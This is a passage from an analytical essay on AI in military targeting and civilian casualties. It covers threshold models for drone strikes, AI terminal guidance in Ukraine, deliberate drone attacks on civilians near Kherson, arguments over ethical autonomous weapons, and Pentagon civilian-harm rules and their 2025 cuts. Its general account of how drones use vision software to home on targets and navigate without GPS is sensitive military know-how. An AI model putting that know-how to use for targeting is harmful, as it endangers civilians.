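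| Weapon | Possible targets per day (T) | Share attacked (a) | Share misidentified (q) | Deaths per strike | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bombs, with human approval | 10 | 50% | 10% | 1.4 | 7 |
| Drones, strict threshold | 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.025 | 5 |
| Drones, middle threshold | 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 0.040 | 20 |
| Drones, loose threshold | 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 0.118 | 94 |

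With the middle threshold, a drone strike kills on average about one thirty-fifth as many civilians as a bomb, but there are 100 times as many strikes, so nearly three times as many civilians die. With the strict threshold, fewer civilians die than under the bombs, even with 40 times as many strikes. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one increases the number of strikes by 60 percent and civilian deaths almost fivefold.

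A commander could lower the threshold for selecting targets on every drone at once. According to one officer, the Israeli army lowered its threshold in Gaza on days when it ran short of targets. With autonomous drones, nobody would review the software's choices, so automation bias would no longer matter, but not even a hasty check would catch the additional errors.

The share of an autonomous weapon's attacks that are mistakes also depends on where it searches. Suppose its software recognises 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian ones for military. On a supply road where 90 of every 100 vehicles are military, it would pick out on average about 86 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, so almost every attack would be correct. In a town where one vehicle in 100 is military, it would pick out on average 0.95 military vehicles and 0.99 civilian ones, so more than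 half of the attacks would be mistakes. Commanders still decide where an autonomous weapon may search and for how long, and that decision could matter more than any improvement in recognition.

Software errors also repeat. A tired analyst may mistake one farm truck for a rocket launcher, but if a drone's software confuses the two, every drone running it will attack that kind of truck. But programmers can correct the fault in the whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do with analysts.

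### The last few hundred metres

Jamming is the main reason for putting AI on drones in Ukraine. Both armies flood the front with radio noise, so pilots often lose control of their drones shortly before impact. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an official who said in 2024 that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50 percent.

With AI guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on the video, then machine vision takes over for the final several hundred metres (Litnarovych, 2026). The onboard computer finds the target again in each new frame and steers to keep it in view, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. Long-range drones also use similar software earlier in the flight. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), they compare the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images to find their position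 without GPS. Near the target, the software searches the live video for military equipment and corrects the course.

If the pilot has chosen the target, a drone with last-mile targeting is no more autonomous than a laser-guided bomb. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Wood and colleagues also distinguish last-mile targeting from weapons that stay autonomous throughout an engagement.

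The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, is closer to being an autonomous weapon. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, says its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, calls its homing semi-autonomous, which suggests that a person still helps choose the target.

The use of this guidance has grown quickly. In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that only 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine bought had it, and that the armed forces wanted to raise the share to at least half that year. Trench Art, a publication on the war, dates the guidance's large-scale use to 2025 on small FPV drones and 2026 on mid-range drones. Janes's defence source said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, or about 110 a day, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and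 targeting. There is no reliable figure for the share of all drones that had this guidance in 2026.

The published hit rates are hard to reconcile. Breaking Defense describes AI-guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit as remotely piloted ones. That is impossible if pilots still hit 50 percent of the time. It can be true only where they hit at most a third of the time, perhaps because the jamming is heavier. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes a Russian Telegram channel that put the Hornet's success rate above 80 percent. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate the weapon's success, though it may want to alarm Russian commanders. RSIS counts only 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts could assess in May 2026, compared with 10,000 launches in the following months, so outsiders cannot check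 the claim.

Some soldiers are less impressed. A Ukrainian drone pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with moving vehicles. Another pilot, in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), said that without AI targeting he could not have made his 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a tank. Either way, a hit rate doesn't measure how often the pilot or the software chose the wrong target.

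Better guidance lets drones complete more attacks. If half of a force's drones become three or four times as likely to hit, the same number of drones will score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Jamming used to stop some attacks on people whom pilots had mistaken for soldiers, and it now stops fewer. A pilot who has lost the link also cannot notice a child and call off the attack. But a jammed drone can fall on a house, and better guidance should make that rarer.

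The casualty figures do not yet show which effect is larger. According to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026), Russian authorities reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured on Russian territory in the first half of 2026, 121 percent more in total than a year earlier. But in occupied parts of Ukraine, UN monitors verified fewer civilian casualties than in 2025. Neither count separates AI-guided drones from other weapons, and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* notes that the monitors have found reports from occupied territory increasingly hard to verify.

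### Cheap precision around Kherson

The evidence on how small drones flown by people harm civilians is much better. UN monitors verified that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 by the end of April 2025. Such casualties were very rare in 2022, but the monthly number doubled in July 2024 and kept rising. UN Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Short and Long-Range Weapons Devastate Lives* (2025) reports that these drones killed 58 civilians and injured 272 in August 2025, more than any other weapon. In June 2026, according to UN News, they killed 89 and injured 588, a record. At that rate, they would cause as many casualties in four and a half months as they did from the start of the war to April 2025.

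The figures for October 2026 were lower, at 68 killed and 380 injured, according to h.ua's *У жовтні 2026 року російські атаки забрали життя щонайменше 372 цивільних* (2026). That was about a fifth of the month's civilian casualties from all weapons. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) puts the total at 372 killed and 1,981 injured.

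Most single attacks hurt only a few people. The monitors documented at least 237 attacks on civilian cars and buses that killed 99 people and injured 469, or about two deaths for every five attacks. The count leaves out attacks that harmed nobody, so the true harm per attack was lower. One guided bomb in Mosul's al-Jadida district killed more people than all of these attacks combined.

The monitors concluded that better targeting had not made civilians safer. Drones followed buses on their regular routes and dropped munitions through the ventilation hatch in the roof. They hit people who were gardening, fishing or cycling to work, and attacked ambulances and rescuers at least 29 times. Near Kherson, a 68-year-old man got out of his car when he saw a drone following it. He tugged at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, but the pilot dropped a shell on him.

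About two-thirds of the casualties were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in the Kherson region. The monitors suggest that pilots may have assumed men were soldiers, much as American officials did when they counted men of military age as combatants. People over 60 were also hit out of proportion to their share of the population, probably because many stayed near the front when others left.

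The Kherson region, where the Dnipro River separates the two armies, accounted for 62 percent of the casualties in government-held territory. A second UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, investigated these attacks and concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity along more than 100 kilometres of the river's right bank (Ukraine Crisis Media Center, *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces’ drone attacks against civilians*, 2025). The commission found a coordinated state policy behind the attacks. The Kyiv Independent reports that the commission drew on more than 300 videos, 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews, and found that the attacks aimed to terrorise the population and empty the area. By October 2025 the commission had extended its findings to over 300 kilometres of the river and added the crime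 of forcible transfer, according to a statement published by UN Ukraine. Saudi Gazette (2025) reports that more than 200 civilians were killed in the three regions concerned.

The monitors had no public footage from Ukrainian drones to review, so they know less about the other side of the front. But the evidence of deliberate attacks around Kherson does not depend on comparing the two sides.

People flew most of these drones, so Kherson is evidence about cheap precision weapons rather than autonomy. As in the Saudi-led bombing of Yemen, the attackers could use accuracy to hit civilians one at a time. Improving q would not have protected them, because the formula covers only civilian deaths that are mistakes or side effects, and these killings were deliberate.

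### Would a machine hold its fire?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. In his view, a robot doesn't need to protect its own life, so it can wait for better evidence when a soldier at a checkpoint might shoot, and it feels no anger when a comrade dies.

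Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack before the weapon fires and blocks any that would break rules taken from the laws of war. He has in mind machines that do narrow tasks alongside soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium until they can do those tasks well enough.

His argument is most convincing for close combat. Some of the small-arms fire that hit civilians in Nasiriyya in 2003 probably came from troops who feared for their lives. The argument applies much less to weapons that already keep their operators safe. The pilots around Kherson could be up to 30 kilometres from the people they attacked. Drone crews in Afghanistan were even farther away, yet they harmed civilians more often than jet pilots did. Poor training, bad information and, in Kherson, orders explain those deaths better than fear does.

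An ethical governor might still have prevented some of the 29 attacks by blocking strikes on ambulances, which carry distinctive emblems that software can learn to recognise. But an army that targets civilians as a matter of policy would not install such a governor, or would remove it, so Arkin's machines can be more restrained than their operators only if their commanders want them to be.

### Killing as a system

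In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, reject the idea that dispassion makes killing more humane. They point out that some of the worst killing in history was orderly and unemotional. They argue that autonomous weapons encourage people to see those they target as objects for a system to process. The people who run the system make fewer moral judgements and feel less responsible for the outcome, which weakens restraints on killing.

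One Israeli officer praised Lavender because "the machine did it coldly", and Renic and Schwarz see that coldness as the danger. His account partly supports their view, but the software was not the only reason he and his colleagues showed so little restraint. Israel's leaders had also loosened the rules.

The attacks in Kherson support half of the argument and complicate the rest. The commission described a regular pattern of attacks by units under a central command, which is systematic killing. But the pilots could see their victims on live video, in some cases with their hands raised, and attacked anyway, so keeping a person in the loop is not enough to ensure restraint.

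Those attacks required a pilot for each drone. Some pilots may have refused, though nobody has counted them, and an army can train only a limited number. Autonomous weapons would remove that limit, along with the people who might later testify about their orders.

Arkin and his critics are partly talking about different terms of the formula. Arkin expects machines to lower q and w, the frequency of mistakes and the harm each one does. Renic and Schwarz worry that attacks will become easier to order, which raises T and a. Both could be right. The average strike would then become safer while more civilians died, as with the middle threshold in the table. Kherson makes Renic and Schwarz's worry more urgent than Arkin's hope, because an army there has used cheap, precise weapons to kill civilians on purpose. It does not show how an army that tries to spare civilians would use autonomous weapons.

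### Geneva and Washington

Governments have only just agreed to begin writing rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states will decide whether the text will be binding only after it is drafted.

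The treaty's 128 members act by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

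The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, and it would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

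Despite its name, the command will cover unmanned systems generally, including ones that people fly remotely. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost. If it succeeds, cost will limit the number of American strikes even less.

Anthropic, an American supplier, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),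 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute matters more for the software that plans and coordinates attacks than for the drones. Small drones in Ukraine steer to their targets using vision software on a cheap onboard computer, and an army can build them without a large language model or the consent of a company that makes one.

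## Which rules decide whether accuracy saves lives?

American drone strikes in Pakistan killed far fewer civilians per strike from 2011, although the drones and missiles were much the same as before. Until July of that year, 263 strikes had killed about 607 civilians, or 2.3 per strike. The next 167 killed about 90, or 0.5 per strike. These figures come from *Double Standards*, by Shyam Raman, Paul Lushenko and Sarah Kreps, who attribute the drop to a stricter rule for approving strikes. The totals use the midpoints of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimates, so they are higher than the minimum counts given earlier.

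### Near certainty in Pakistan

Under George W. Bush, officials needed only "reasonable certainty" about a target and could accept some civilian deaths. In May 2013 Barack Obama announced a stricter standard for strikes outside recognised war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that they had identified the target correctly and that the strike would not kill or injure any civilians. The rule had taken effect about 18 to 30 months before the announcement.

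The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity. They took July 2011 as the start of the rule, fitted separate trend lines to monthly civilian deaths before and after it, and measured the gap between the lines at that date. If nothing else changed abruptly then, the gap is the effect of the rule. They estimate that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike, and about 320 in total.

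They found no similar jump in the number of strikes, which declined gradually. The rule therefore seems to have worked by making each strike safer, without the increase in strikes that rebound would predict. This is likely because a better weapon brings more targets under the existing limit on civilian deaths, whereas a stricter rule lowers the limit.

The rule's starting date is unknown, so how much of the fall it caused is less certain. The researchers chose July 2011 partly from interviews with officials and partly because a statistical search found a break in the casualty data around then. When a date is chosen because noisy data show a sharp drop there, a test of the same data will probably find that deaths dropped on that date.

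The estimates also shrink to about nine deaths a month and one per strike when the researchers include four years on either side of the date instead of less than two. None of the main results is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level under their most cautious test. When they treat each strike as a separate observation, they find no significant jump in civilian deaths.

The study also has no comparison area, because the researchers lacked suitable data for Afghanistan. They therefore can't fully separate the rule's effect from other changes in Pakistan, such as the deaths of many senior militants or shifts in how the survivors behaved. Still, the fall is too large to be a counting error, since the earlier strikes killed about two civilians each even without October 2006, when 81 civilians died. The stricter rule probably best explains much of the improvement, but 320 lives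 is only a rough estimate.

### Fewer bombs on Afghan houses

A rule that protects civilians may put soldiers at greater risk. The Pakistan drone campaign provides little evidence of this because American troops were not fighting on the ground there, unlike in Afghanistan.

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, directed leaders at all levels to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to die. According to Just Security, troops could use air-launched weapons or artillery against residential compounds only "under very limited and prescribed conditions", which are classified. The directive also restricted when troops could enter homes and banned the use of force against mosques except in self-defence.

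McChrystal also introduced an award for "courageous restraint". *Double Standards*, citing research by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, reports that the initiative soon failed because it saved civilians but increased American casualties. Sewall, who directed a military study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2010, rejects the idea that protecting civilians necessarily endangers troops. In her field research there, she found many measures that helped both. She argues that where some risk does shift to soldiers, a small increase for them may make civilians much safer.

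Both views could be right, because the danger of holding fire depends on what else the troops can do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* gives an example from 2010. Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, was escorting an Army convoy when it came under fire from four directions in an Afghan town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because the bombs would have destroyed neighbouring houses and the enemy fire was doing little damage. Fifteen minutes later, a gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions. If the enemy had aimed better, or the gunship had been an hour away, Americans might have died because the pilots held back.

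Comparing casualties before and after July 2009 would not be enough to show how the rules for air strikes affected American losses. The United States was sending more troops to Afghanistan at the time, and heavier ground fighting would have raised those losses under any rules.

### Limits on a strike and limits on a campaign

McChrystal's directive restricted attacks on one kind of place. Rules can also limit the expected deaths from a single strike, the uncertainty allowed about a target's identity, or the total deaths in an area over a given period.

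| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty cut-off per strike | One strike with many expected civilian deaths | Many strikes just below the cut-off; misidentification |
| Standard of certainty about identity | Strikes on doubtful targets | Deaths of bystanders near genuine targets; any number of strikes |
| Cap on total deaths | Further strikes once the total reaches the cap | One very deadly strike that fits under the cap |

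Obama's rule combined a cut-off of about zero expected civilian deaths with a strict standard for identifying targets. The strict standard was needed because analysts who mistake a family for fighters don't count them as civilians, so the cut-off doesn't protect them. The cut-off was still needed for cases such as a wedding, where analysts may correctly identify a militant leader but a strike could also kill other guests.

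Strict standards can be slow to meet. David Deptula, a retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria. He blamed rules that required 100 percent certainty of no collateral damage for some targets. Governments can also keep a standard but narrow where it applies. According to Just Security, the first Trump administration kept the near-certainty rule but exempted parts of Somalia by relabelling them "areas of active hostilities".

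Neither a cut-off nor a standard of identity limits the number of strikes. Shay, who applied the Jevons paradox to drones, concludes that approving strikes case by case is no longer adequate. He suggests a limit on civilian deaths within a given area and period. Once that limit was reached, commanders could launch no more missions there. He expects this would lead commanders to choose the most valuable targets that endanger the fewest people. To set the limit, analysts would estimate how many deaths in each region would provoke an unacceptable backlash, which he admits would not be simple.

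In the earlier example of ten targets, the old weapon killed 18 civilians in three strikes. The new one, with the same cut-off of 10 per strike, killed 25 in five. Suppose commanders must also keep the total to 18. With the new weapon, striking the four safest targets would kill 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 civilians. A fifth strike would bring the total to 25, so they stop at four. They hit one more target than with the old weapon, and two fewer civilians die. Halving the cut-off to 5 instead would reduce deaths to nine, but the attacker would hit only three targets, the same number as with the old weapon.

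The cap makes a bigger difference if software lengthens the list. With a second, identical list of ten targets, the cut-off alone would permit ten strikes and 50 deaths. Under the cap, commanders could strike the three safest targets on each list, six in all, and kill 18 people. The longer list would give them safer targets to choose from without raising the total. But the cap still needs a cut-off, because without one commanders could use almost the whole allowance on a single target where the new weapon would kill 17.

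### Objections to a cap

Fighters who learned of a cap could exploit it. Just Security describes opponents who use human shields, and some who try to cause civilian deaths they can blame on their enemy. A cut-off already rewards the use of shields, because a commander with enough civilians around him is safe from attack. A cap could reward these tactics more, because a few deadly strikes would use up the allowance and protect every fighter in the district until the next period began.

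A government could keep the size of its cap secret or let senior officials approve exceptions. But Peter Gersten got every exception he asked for in the campaign against Islamic State, so a cap with easy exceptions might not restrain anyone.

A cap could also prevent a strike that would have saved lives. Deptula still objects to the decision not to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in 2001, asking, "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" Nobody can know, and the same question could be used to justify almost any strike. A cap would need an exception for troops defending themselves. If it covered only air strikes, commanders might use artillery instead, and the resulting deaths would not be counted.

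Shay had counter-insurgency in mind, where civilian deaths can help the enemy recruit. Deptula expects American forces to attack thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. He thinks tools for limiting collateral damage would be little use there, partly because the most important commanders would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. A Pentagon official disagreed, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that speed puts civilians at much greater risk and that Chinese jamming could make weapons miss their targets and hit civilians. Civilians would need protection in such a war too, but it would be hard to choose a total in advance that restrained commanders and still let them keep fighting.

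Counting the deaths may be the hardest part of enforcing a cap on civilian deaths. A cap on predicted deaths would leave out every family misidentified as a military target, but a cap on actual deaths requires a reliable count, which the American military did not have for Iraq and Syria. Commanders close to the limit would also have a new reason to doubt reports of civilian deaths. An independent body could count the deaths instead, but it would often have no access to the sites.

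Even a workable cap depends on leaders keeping it in place, and Israel dropped its daily limit in Gaza after two days.

*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece by Brian Hudson, proposes a related rule that a single disaster would trigger, instead of a running total. It borrows the "error budget" from software engineering, where too many failures halt new releases until engineers fix the problem. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would stop using the AI system involved for comparable missions, allow an independent review and publicly explain the system's role.

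This avoids having to choose a total, but someone would still have to decide what counts as grave harm and which missions are comparable. Maven supported almost all the American strikes on Iran, so a broad suspension after Minab could have halted much of the campaign. Commanders would therefore have a strong incentive to define comparable missions narrowly. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences targeting, but it does not require automatic suspensions.

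### The Pentagon's plan of 2022

The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to reduce civilian harm, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022, relied less on numerical limits than on assigning people to look for mistakes. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), staff would map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them in depth. "Red teams" would challenge the evidence for a target to guard against misidentification.

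The plan also created a steering committee of senior officials and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff, collected lessons and advised commands. The Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions by October 2024, according to Stimson Center (2024), a report from a Washington think tank. Central Command added red-team and civilian-environment analysts to the targeting process for its strikes on the Houthis in Yemen.

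The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, judged that the department had mostly completed more than half of the plan's objectives by February 2025, but had fully completed none. Slow hiring and poor management caused some of the delays. The steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, in the plan's final year. The Government Accountability Office had recommended setting goals and measures to find out whether the plan was working, but the Pentagon did not agree to set them. Without them, nobody can say how many lives the plan saved, if any.

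### The cuts of 2025

Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in January 2025 and soon asked his commanders about cutting the programme. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), he offered them three choices: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close everything. Nine commanders chose the first, the smallest cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme.

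The cuts went further than any of them wanted. In March, staff learned that the policy office and the centre would close, as Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. The centre survived because the law requires one, but the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that law.

| Staff | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All civilian-harm work | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
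| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to function. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) puts the centre's staff losses at about two-thirds, but the report's own figures work out to more than three-quarters. The Army also stopped funding a database of civilian-harm reports that was due to begin operating in October 2025. The database would have made it much easier to count actual deaths, which a cap would require.

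Officials gave several reasons. Current and former officials told ProPublica, whose report Defense One published, that Hegseth considered the work "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". He later told generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. In *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), one Army official described the centre's move into other Army offices as streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining". The annual report cites only changed resource priorities.

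The argument that the programme made forces less lethal is weak, because the commanders responsible for fighting rejected it. Central Command said the programme made its forces more lethal and that cutting it would increase the risk of misidentification. The DoD Inspector General reports that the Joint Staff and other commands gave similar warnings and added that striking the wrong target wastes munitions. The savings were also small by Pentagon standards, since all the civilian-harm work cost about $80 million a year. The argument that the programme was poorly managed is stronger, but it is a reason to run the programme better.

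It is harder to show that the cuts killed civilians. By the Pentagon's count, American strikes on Yemen in the spring of 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Most died in two strikes. But during that campaign the cuts were still under way, and the centre was helping Central Command assess reports of harm. By the time of the Minab strike, only one specialist remained at Central Command. A full team might have noticed the school, but it would have needed the time and authority to question that target. Allam also reports that the administration let lower-ranking officers authorise force and broadened the categories of targets, so staffing was not the only change.

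Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre's staff could not investigate Minab afterwards. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, told Turse that the Pentagon kept a remnant of the centre mainly so it could say it was following the law. The office of Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department was complying with the law because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also gives the centre specific tasks.

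In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of the original number. The commanders supported him, and in August Defense One reported that a partial revival might come soon. In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of an international group on protecting civilians, although it had helped to found the group (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

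### Software that looks for civilians

AI could do some of the checking that these staff did. Larry Lewis, whose study compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan, has worked on this at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US government. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations and finds that each involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, suggest four places to start:

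- Software could watch the area around a target and warn the crew when more people appear.
- It could compare the images behind a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and point out changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building.
- It could warn a crew that the vehicle it is following is no longer the one it started with.
- It could recognise protective symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent, that people have missed.

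Crews often concentrate on the target and fail to notice someone walking towards it, which the warning about people nearby is meant to address. Just Security describes a way to do this without AI, by having a second drone watch the surroundings while the first guides the weapon, but a second drone isn't always available. A warning after the crew has fired helps only if they can still steer the missile away. The software would also miss families inside buildings, as the crews in Khan's files did.

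Rechecking targets against newer images and public records could help more. The school at Minab had a public website with photographs of its pupils, so software would not have needed secret intelligence to identify it.

Such a check could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are really schools, clinics or homes. Software that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would give analysts about 58 targets to examine instead of 1,000. At an hour each, two analysts could finish in four days, though the two wrong targets the software missed would stay on the list.

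Palantir, which makes Maven, has demonstrated a tool called Collateral Concern Check, which searches a chosen distance around a target for schools, hospitals and housing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It always consults the no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent photographs. Another Palantir program, which the Air Force already uses, has optional AI that can search videos, social media and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians. Users choose the sources, the distance and the number of checks, so a hurried unit could run a very limited check.

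The Civilian Protection Center also built tools before and during the cuts. It developed a layer for Maven that puts information about the civilian population on the same map as the targets, and adapted it for civilian-harm officers at regional commands. It also built a prototype AI assistant. In an exercise by the 18th Airborne Corps, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent, according to the Department of War. Three other Army corps then asked for access.

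That result is about speed, and the published account gives no error rate or estimate of harm prevented. Staff who need only 3 percent of the time can check about 33 times as many targets, which would barely keep up with the European general's increase from ten targets a day to 300. If commanders kept the number of targets steady, the same staff could check each one far more often.

Militaries therefore have parts of this software, but there is little evidence that it has protected civilians in combat. The Australian armed forces have tested the recognition of protective symbols in field experiments and found it useful. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to field tools chosen to reduce civilian harm. Palantir's checks and the centre's prototypes go a step further, though the Pentagon cut most of the centre's staff in the same year that the centre tested the assistant.
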